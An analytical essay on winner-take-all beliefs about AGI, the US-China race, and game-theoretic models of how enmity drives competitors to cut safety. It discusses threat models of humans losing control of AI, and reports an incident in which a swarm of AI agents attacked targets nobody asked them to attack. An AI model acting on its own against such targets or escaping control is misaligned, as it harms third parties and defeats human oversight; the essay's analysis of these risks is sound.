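# Winner-take-all beliefs about AGI and the perceived cost of losing the race

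## What the winner-take-all belief says and where it comes from

The winner-take-all belief about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is that the first state or company to build it will gain enough power to dominate the rest of the world, and will keep that power permanently. It comes up mostly in arguments about the United States and China, and sometimes about rival companies. A country that comes second in developing an ordinary technology can buy it, copy it, or do without it for a few years, but people who hold this belief expect a country that comes second to AGI to live on the winner's terms from then on. A government that expects this may accept considerable danger to avoid losing.

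### Terms

AGI means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set a higher bar in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), where AGI must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive domain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

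An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that happens when AI systems help develop better AI systems, which are then better at AI research themselves. Rendall and colleagues note that this feedback loop could run through algorithms and software, the quality of AI chips, or the capacity to manufacture them. According to the winner-take-all belief, an intelligence explosion could turn a small head start into a huge one.

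Here, "disaster" means an outcome of AI development that ruins winner and loser alike, such as permanent loss of human control over AI. A rival's victory is not a disaster in this sense, however much the loser dreads it. Separate terms help because much of the argument about racing depends on how far apart the two outcomes are.

The remaining term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage is relative to what everyone else has, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. The United States and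 Russia, for example, can each devastate the other with nuclear weapons, but neither can control the other.

### Four links

The one-sentence version of the belief compresses a longer argument:

1. The first to build AGI gains a lead that its rivals cannot close.
2. The lead gives it military and economic dominance over everyone else.
3. The dominance lasts.
4. The rival, if it were the winner, would use its dominance badly.

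*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs most of this argument from the statements of people who believe it, and calls it the "dominance doctrine". The argument begins when AI systems can do most or all of AI research, so that human researchers are no longer the bottleneck. Shortages of computing power or energy might still slow progress, but AI could ease those too, for instance by speeding up the design and production of chips. The pace of progress then depends on how good a developer's own systems are at research. The developer with the best systems improves fastest, so its lead grows at an increasing rate. Even a small lead at the start of this process would become impossible to close.

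The leader then uses its AI to develop military technology. Amadori and colleagues' examples include cyberattacks that could disable a rival's means of retaliation, defences that would undo nuclear deterrence, large coordinated drone swarms, and an explosion in industrial production. At some point the leader can neutralise its opponents quickly and with little harm to itself. It can also use that superiority, or just the threat of it, to shut down every other AI programme. Shutting them down is supposed to make its dominance permanent, because a rival programme would be the most obvious way for it to lose its position. Amadori and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear whether a state that won the race could remain stable internally.

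Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual fear about what the winner would do with the world, which is that an authoritarian state would spread human-rights abuses, abolish free and fair elections and entrench totalitarian control of its population. They add that even a winner with milder plans would gravely threaten the national security of a state it opposed.

The conclusion that losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster depends on all four links. If rivals can close the gap, coming second puts them at a disadvantage for only some months or years. If the lead does not bring dominance, the loser faces a stronger competitor but can still defend itself. If the dominance fades, the loser has a bad period and then a chance to recover. If the winner would govern tolerably, the loser gives up influence and independence, which is a serious loss but much less bad than a disaster.

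A chain of four links like this is less likely to hold than it feels. Somebody who is 80% confident in each link, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41% confident in the whole chain (0.8⁴). Each estimate has to assume the earlier links hold because the links are not independent. An intelligence explosion extreme enough to give one developer a lead that rivals could not close would also make military dominance more likely. Multiplying four separate guesses that ignore this dependence could therefore make the whole chain look less likely than it is.

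The chain also depends on the winner staying in control of its AGI. Amadori and colleagues use this condition to distinguish the dominance doctrine from what they call the "extinction doctrine". Believers in the two doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but believers in the extinction doctrine expect humans to lose control of it. So a person can accept that a *controlled* superintelligence would conquer the world and still think that no country will win.

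Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide the case for racing a little differently, into four assumptions. Two roughly match the links above: that controlling AGI while competitors do not brings a decisive strategic advantage, and that national security depends on who gets that advantage. The other two are that AGI is feasible soon and that somebody else is racing for it, or is likely to. These two affect whether anyone needs to hurry, not whether the first AGI would let its owner dominate the world. Someone can therefore hold the winner-take-all belief and see no reason to race, because they think AGI is fifty years off or that the supposed rival isn't trying.

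### Weaker claims that sound similar

Leadership in AI might bring large profits, diplomatic influence or an ordinary military edge. These claims are much easier to defend than the winner-take-all belief, and people switch between the two without noticing. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, can be read as a claim about market share or about world domination.

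A person can take AI very seriously and still reject the strong version. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine and predicts many AI arms races instead of one. Being ahead in electricity was very valuable, but there was no point at which anyone had won. Amadori and colleagues group similar views as the "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much or nearly all of the work people do and speeds up science and growth, but never yields a military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others.

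Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in a footnote why the difference matters so much. A race needs a finish line. Nobody talks about a "GDP race", because no level of national income ends the contest. A decisive strategic advantage would be a finish line, and it is hard to see what else would be. Without that advantage, they write, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", since the winner could not dominate the other nations, at least not all of them together, and they might catch up in time.

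That seems right, although the qualifier "much of" matters. A few years of clearly superior weapons could be enough to win a war over a border or an island, which would be horrible for the people who lived there. But governments have faced losses of that size before, and few would knowingly accept a serious chance of human extinction to avoid one. Such a trade looks reasonable only if the full chain holds.

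### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of the belief is the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind.

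In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that people who quote this passage tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He notes that they also tend to omit a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good was already worried about control, but he describes "man" building the machine and benefiting from it, with no contest between nations.

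Good wrote about competition later, in a 1998 autobiographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's assistant. By then he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. This is nearly the opposite of the winner-take-all worry, because Good feared that racing would produce a disaster whichever country was ahead.

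Bostrom supplied the idea of a single winner in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom thought a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology was one plausible route to a singleton, and he cited Eric Drexler's 1980s book *Engines of Creation* for this scenario. An agency with a decisive lead in such a technology could use it to stop others from catching up. The resulting order "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

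By 2005 Bostrom had described the lead, the dominance and the permanence, all as possibilities. He thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and he counted a democratic world republic as one. He also listed avoiding dangerous arms races among the advantages of a singleton, which is somewhat at odds with how later writers used the idea.

Bostrom explained why a bad singleton would be so much worse than a bad state. A state that ruins itself today may fall behind its competitors, or other states may invade it. Some of its people can leave. Ideas and technology arrive from abroad, and better-run countries give reformers examples to cite. Nothing would exist outside a bad singleton, so none of these protections would operate. The fear of a rival's permanent victory rests largely on this point, even among people who haven't read Bostrom.

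*Superintelligence* then gave the lead its current name, "decisive strategic advantage", and dealt separately with whether the front-runner would get one and whether it would go on to form a singleton. A state could have the advantage without choosing to use it.

The most famous political statement of the idea is vaguer than any of this. On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in artificial intelligence would be "the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). The Associated Press, in *Putin* (2017), also reported a part of the speech that is more relevant here, in which he said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how. In the famous line, Putin referred to leadership in AI generally and did not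 explain how a leader would come to rule. The line could be read as the winner-take-all belief, or as a politician telling students that the technology is important.

Many people took it as the former, or something close to it. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reported that by April 2019 Putin's view had "become commonplace in global capitals", though the article itself argued that the arms-race story misidentifies the danger. By then, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, and China had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A nervous rival may mistake a plan to lead an industry for a plan to take over the world.

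In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as the risks of an actual race. These included corner-cutting on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since industry research groups were competing for limited talent and states were announcing ambitious goals. But they worried that the framing could help bring about the race it described, and they looked for other framings that might encourage collaboration. All the parts of the belief, along with a warning about it, were in circulation well before the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published his 2024 essay urging the free world to reach superintelligence first.

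### Shared disasters and private fears

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of an AI race: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of AI. Loss of control would affect everyone, including the roughly four in five people who live in neither the United States nor China. A victory by one country, by contrast, mainly worries the country racing against it.

Economists would recognise part of this as an externality, a harm that a decision-maker imposes on others without bearing it. *International Races for Risky Technologies (2022)*, a draft paper on competition between states, cites a long line of research in which externalities and competition together lead to greater risk-taking. A government that hurries still cares about disaster, since its own citizens would suffer too, but it weighs that risk against a rival's victory, which it also dreads. Someone in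 Kenya or Brazil faces the same risk but may see fairly little difference between two foreign winners.

If every step of the winner-take-all argument held, people outside the race would also have to live under the winner, and some of them, such as people in Taiwan, would care which one it was. Still, most of the world fears a particular winner less than people in Washington or Beijing do, and has just as much at stake in avoiding disaster.

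How much risk a competitor will accept therefore depends on how bad it thinks a rival's safe success would be compared with a disaster. This is called enmity, and it runs from 0 (the rival's success is as good as its own) to 1 (the rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Believing that the rival would dominate permanently and brutally pushes enmity towards 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that it may belong well below 1, because human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's decisive advantage.

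## The case that democracies must reach AGI first, 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest public case for winning the race in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. The chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", covers all four links of the winner-take-all belief. Its argument about safety makes his position more cautious than the title suggests.

### Aschenbrenner's five premises

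1. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technology did against Iraq in 1991, and would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them.
2. China can compete. It could outbuild the United States in power supply and data centres, and it could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, from American laboratories with weak security.
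3. A dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. AI could detect dissent, and robotic soldiers and police would never join a coup.
4. Treaties would be too easy to break. Each government would fear that the other was about to rush ahead, and being first would be worth too much for either to wait.
5. A coalition of democracies with a "healthy lead" could use some of it to make AI safe.

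Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance". He calls it "plausible" that a few months would be enough, but only if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

His premise about treaties depends on a lead of months being decisive. If a lead has to last two years to be decisive, a country that secretly breaks a treaty must avoid detection for much of that time, and the others have a chance to notice and restart their own programmes. In a footnote, he contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. This contrast is a good reason to doubt AI treaties if a lead of months is decisive, but a weaker one if the lead has to last years.

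He is also less sure about China than his tone implies. He says he doesn't know the intentions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and that it might leave other countries alone. He fears the Party because of its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, and because he thinks nobody could remove it once it had superintelligence. His case doesn't depend on American values being correct. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, which is why he wants a world where people can still notice their mistakes and change course.

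### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's fifth premise is that a large lead lowers the chance of disaster. Getting through an intelligence explosion safely might require stopping for six months partway through, or moving a large share of computing power to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. A country two years ahead could do this, but he writes that one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety", and he expects it to rush on for fear of what its rival is doing. Even if it won, he thinks the victory would probably be pyrrhic.

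So he wants the United States to be far ahead, and faster research is only one way to achieve that. His most urgent recommendation is to lock down the laboratories so that China can't copy what they discover. Better security would widen the gap without speeding up anyone's research, and might even slow the American laboratories a little.

Estimates of the American lead over China vary. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, reported that industry leaders and experts thought Chinese models were a few months behind American ones, although the United States was far ahead in the quality and quantity of its AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. Only the top of that range reaches the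 two years that Aschenbrenner calls healthy. If the lead is a few months, the United States is much closer to the situation he considers most dangerous, and his argument gives more reason for alarm than for confidence.

The Astral Codex Ten article accepts that the free world should reach AGI first, but argues that safety rules would shrink its lead by very little, if at all. A person can therefore want democracies to win and still see no reason to weaken safety regulation.

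Aschenbrenner expects an eventual agreement with China. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would have it offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. But China would have to rely on a promise that, by his first premise, nobody could force the United States to keep. Chinese leaders who saw that moment coming might prefer to attack or sabotage the American programme first. Aschenbrenner recognises this danger, and the offer is partly meant to prevent it.

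### Other statements, from Andreessen to Trump

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had put the point more bluntly in 2023. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as saying that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not. He was arguing against AI safety regulation and dismissed the idea that AI might kill everyone, so he saw no serious risk of disaster to weigh against the benefits of racing.

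In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked who would control the future of AI. He said that either the United States and its allies would lead or authoritarian governments would, and that there was no third possibility. His examples of what authoritarian leaders would do with a lead were demanding user data from companies, spying on citizens and building better cyberweapons. These are serious harms, but governments already do all three, and doing so has not given any of them control of the world.

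In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. It would then use military superiority to pressure other countries to join and AI's economic benefits to attract them. Amodei thought that even a temporary advantage might be enough, because the coalition could use it to bring most of the world over to its side. His argument therefore doesn't depend entirely on rivals being unable to catch up, since they could be isolated before they did.

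A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, so the analogy fits a temporary advantage better than a permanent one.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance in AI. It said the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set technical standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, a more modest prize than "dominance" suggests. The plan also compared the contest to the space race. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon but remained a superpower for another two decades.

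The language became stronger in September 2026, when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at an event in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that if China pulled away, nothing else would matter. Taken literally, this puts enmity at or very near 1. He also argued against a pause, saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. His remarks may not have been a considered estimate, because the Straits Times report suggests that he was answering Americans who object to large data centres near their homes.

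Six days later, Donald Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that this was the third time in three days that Trump had pushed back against calls for safety regulation. He was using the slogan as a reason not to slow down, whatever he meant by winning.

The table sets these statements against the four links.

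| Statement | Rivals can't catch up | The lead brings dominance | The dominance lasts | The rival would use it badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Not argued | Asserted | Not argued | Asserted |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Argued, if progress is fast enough | Argued | Argued as a possibility | Feared, with doubt about China's intentions |
| Altman, July 2024 | Not argued | Partly | Suggested | Asserted |
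| Amodei, October 2024 | Not required | Argued | Hoped for, if democracies lead | Asserted |
| Commission, November 2024 | Not argued | Implied by the nuclear comparison | Not argued | Implied |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Not argued | Benefits rather than control | Not argued | Implied |
| Bessent, September 2026 | Feared | Asserted | Implied | Implied |
| Trump, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

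Everyone discussed here except Trump at least implies that a Chinese lead would be bad for other countries, but only Aschenbrenner argues at any length that rivals couldn't catch up. The case for accepting a high risk of disaster depends on both claims. Most of these people defended only one or two steps of the argument, though reading their statements one after another can give the impression that many of them independently defended all of it.

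### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

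His plan, which stops short of a complete halt, starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then has companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He argues that even an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger.

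In the same essay, Amodei says he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the two reasons Amodei gives. The first is that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. The second is that if Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

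Only the second reason, which assumes that China succeeds safely, concerns enmity. The first is that China is more likely to cause a disaster, which would make a Chinese lead worrying even if China had no wish to dominate anyone. This reason depends on American companies being more careful than Chinese ones. They may be, but the incident that alarmed Amodei happened at an American company, and he says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His evidence suggests a smaller difference between the two countries' companies than his sentence about China does.

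Amodei combines his two positions by limiting the slowdown. As Bauschard describes it, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because slowing by more could let Chinese projects pull ahead. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using the lead for safety work. If American companies were eight months ahead and spent six of those months on alignment research, their lead would shrink to two months, which Aschenbrenner thought left no room for caution. Spending all eight would leave the two sides level.

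A lead of a few months is also shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. To gain that much time, the United States has to hold China back or persuade it to slow down too. Amodei proposes doing both, by keeping the restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by holding talks with it. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, those talks could go through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

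The New Indian Express article objects that the essay asks the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. The two aims are compatible in principle, since chip controls are supposed to slow China without speeding up American companies. The harder problem is getting China to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. Amodei's plan needs an answer to her question, particularly if the existing lead alone is too short to allow the slowdown.

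### Is the danger shown or only asserted?

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need strong defences. But he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei says that China is authoritarian and might get ahead, then concludes that it could dominate democracies. Bauschard says debaters would call this "an incomplete link chain".

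To complete the argument, Amodei would have to say what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots or more AI in its factories. To turn a better model into drones, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished weapons to where the fighting is. Bauschard's example of a lead that would be frightening is a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems can't detect, counter or recover from. A higher place on a leaderboard doesn't establish that one side has that specific advantage over the other.

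He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. This part of the objection is weaker, because Amodei writes in the passage that Chinese projects may fail to control their AI and that, if they succeed, they will have a powerful weapon.

The charge that Amodei asserts his conclusion rather than arguing for it is fair to the passage itself, where drones are the only mechanism he mentions. He and his company have said more elsewhere. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, for example, describes the CCP as the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism. That supports fears for people in China and in any country it came to control, but it doesn't show how China would gain that control. Aschenbrenner does try to explain that step, so anyone defending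 Amodei's conclusion probably has to use Aschenbrenner's argument and rely on its assumptions about speed.

Bauschard neither shows nor claims to show that the danger is small. His questions matter because of what people use the claim to justify. A vague worry about China is a reasonable basis for spending money on cyber defence, but accepting a serious chance of disaster requires some idea of how likely Chinese domination is and how bad it would be.

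### The same fear between companies

The winner-take-all belief also appears in disputes between AI laboratories that involve no foreign government. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed their OpenAI co-founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman about who should control the company. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman said that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They noted that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, might create one, and said they shared the concern.

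They then wrote that if an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis would be so bad, it was a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. The fear was that one person might end up with power that nobody could take back. It had little to do with authoritarian government, since Hassabis was a scientist running a company in London. On that view, beating the rival laboratory solves only part of the problem, because the winner's own leader might be dangerous too.

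The email is also some evidence that people in the industry believed this privately years before they said it to Congress. The evidence is imperfect because the writers were negotiating over control of OpenAI and the argument helped their side.

### How companies used the race in Washington

Public statements raise more doubts about motive. *When the Chips Are Down*, published in April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology companies and investors used the race with China to win policies they wanted. One of the co-authors had already set out much of the research in the Transformer article.

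Technology executives were citing competition with China well before most politicians had heard of AGI. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that if the United States restricted innovation in areas like facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, when Congress had good reason to consider stricter rules. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the military, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. In January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

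It is hard to know how much difference the lobbying made. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the military had its own reasons for wanting AI. Officials and companies did use the race to argue for different policies. Under Joe Biden, officials used it to justify tight controls on chip exports, partly because some of them thought the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Under Trump, companies and officials used it to argue for fewer rules at home. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

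The people making the argument often stand to gain from it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government support. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essays, and Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. Tarun Chhabra, who advised the Biden White House on technology before joining Anthropic, told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Controls on those chips also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

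Even a call for caution can benefit the company that makes it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown, but grants that the concern may be genuine.

But people with money at stake can still be right, and the Transformer article accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. The belief also has supporters outside the industry. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, calls on the "Free World" to win the AGI race, while warning that whoever wins would still face existential risks. The critics also have some ties to the people they criticise. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for two of the research organisations that it says helped shape the Biden administration's thinking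 on China.

A speaker's motives matter most when they give no reasons. Aschenbrenner sets out his premises, so readers can check them without considering his investments. Bessent gave very little argument for his claim that nothing else would matter, so his listeners mainly had to decide how far to trust his judgement.

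## How the belief raises the risk a competitor will accept

Suppose a country can finish its AGI project now, with some chance of disaster, or hold back and let a rival finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a scale for comparing such outcomes in a mathematical model of an AI race. The country's own safe success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and the rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity.

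### The acceptable risk

In the simplest case, the rival's project is perfectly safe and the country is sure to win if it hurries. Holding back is worth 1 − e, and hurrying with a chance p of disaster is worth 1 − p on average, so the country does better by hurrying whenever p is less than e. A government that thinks defeat is a tenth as bad as a disaster (e = 0.1) would therefore accept up to a 10% chance of disaster to avoid defeat, and one that thinks defeat is nine tenths as bad would accept up to 90%.

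The rival's project probably isn't perfectly safe. If it has a chance q of causing a disaster, holding back is worth only (1 − q)(1 − e), because the rival has to succeed safely before anyone can live with the result. The acceptable risk becomes:

acceptable risk = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − e)

With e at 0.5 and q at 10%, this is 55%. With e at 0 it equals q, so a country that doesn't care who wins would still replace a rival whose project was more dangerous than its own. Amodei has two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. His worry that Chinese projects would be careless raises q, and his worry that China would dominate democracies raises e.

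Few competitors can be sure of winning. Suppose a country can either hold back and let a perfectly safe rival win, or hurry and start a race that each side has an even chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster whoever wins. At an enmity of 0.5, the acceptable risk falls from 50% if the country is certain to win to 33% at even odds, because it may run the risk and lose anyway. A government that overestimates its chances will accept too much danger even if it has judged the rival correctly.

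Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the simplest case, an official tolerates a double-digit risk once e exceeds 0.1.

### How the four links add up to enmity

The winner-take-all belief raises e by making it seem likely that the rival would rule permanently. The following formula illustrates how, but it isn't a published result and its input numbers are invented.

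e = L·D·P·b + (1 − L·D·P)·b₀

L is the chance that the first competitor to reach AGI gains a lead nobody can close. D is the chance that such a lead brings dominance, and P is the chance that the dominance is permanent. Their product is the chance that a rival's victory leads to its permanent dominance. b is how bad that dominance would be, and b₀ is the ordinary harm of coming second, such as lost markets and influence. Both use the same scale as e, on which a disaster is 1.

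Suppose everyone agrees that permanent rival rule would be 90% as bad as a disaster (b = 0.9) and ordinary second place 5% as bad (b₀ = 0.05). Their enmity then depends on how much of the chain they believe.

| Confidence in L, D and P | Chance of permanent rival rule | Enmity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each | 72.9% | about 67% |
| 0.9 for two of them, 0.5 for the third | 40.5% | about 39% |
| 0.7 each | 34.3% | about 34% |
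| 0.5 each | 12.5% | about 16% |

The people in the top and bottom rows think the rival would be equally terrible, but they disagree about how AI research speeds up, what it does for armies and whether an empire built on it could fall. If the rival's project is safe and both people are sure of winning, the person in the top row will accept about four times as much risk as the person in the bottom row.

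Serious doubt about one link lowers enmity from 67% to 39%, so someone who has carefully established two of the links still can't take the last one for granted. Doubt about the rival's character has a similar effect. With the first three links each at 0.9, lowering b from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces enmity to about 38%.

However, rejecting most of the belief doesn't reduce the acceptable risk to zero. Someone who gives the chain only a 10% probability still has an enmity of 13.5%, because the unlikely outcome is so bad. To argue against accepting any double-digit risk, a sceptic who uses this formula therefore needs to show that permanent rule is very unlikely or would be much less bad than a disaster.

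The formula counts temporary domination as an ordinary loss, which is too mild, since a decade under foreign control would be much worse than losing some markets. If temporary domination were 30% as bad as a disaster, enmity would rise from 67% to 69% in the top row and from 16% to 19% in the bottom row. The change is small in the top row because domination is rarely temporary there, and in the bottom row because domination is unlikely.

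### What happens when every team reasons this way

So far, the level of danger has been fixed, and a country could only accept or refuse it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors choose how dangerous to make their projects, and each has to consider what the others will choose. The model has four steps.

1. Each team receives a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ.
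2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels no longer matter.

The maximum, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. When µ is large, a weak team can't make up the difference even by abandoning safety. At µ = 1, dropping every precaution exactly offsets the largest possible difference in skill.

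Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level, s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of s·e, so the cut brings an expected gain of about ε·s·e/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has probability 1/n with n teams, so the expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain and loss are equal, at s = µ/(e·n), or at complete safety if that number is 1 or more.

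With two teams and µ = 1, both teams take full precautions when enmity (e) is at most 0.5, and take fewer precautions as it rises above that. The chance of disaster is 33% at an enmity of 0.75 and 50% at an enmity of 1.

When every team knows every team's capability, the result depends on the capability gap ∆ between the top two teams. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team could overtake by choosing a level just below s − ∆. Winning that way would be worth about s − ∆ to the second team, while losing is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = ∆/e. If the leader chose a higher safety level than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

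Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. At an enmity of 0.2, it can be completely safe and still win. At 0.5, the highest safety level that still lets it win is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster, and at 1 the chance is 80%. The lead needed for complete safety equals the enmity. This supports Aschenbrenner's point that a large lead leaves room for caution, but in the model the winner-take-all belief also increases the lead required, so a country that convinces its rival that second place means subjugation makes its own lead less useful for safety.

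In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity, so weaker teams take more risk. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster stays at about a third even when enmity is almost 0. A strong team that added precautions might lose to a weaker team taking fewer, so it doesn't add them.

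Putting two teams and µ = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

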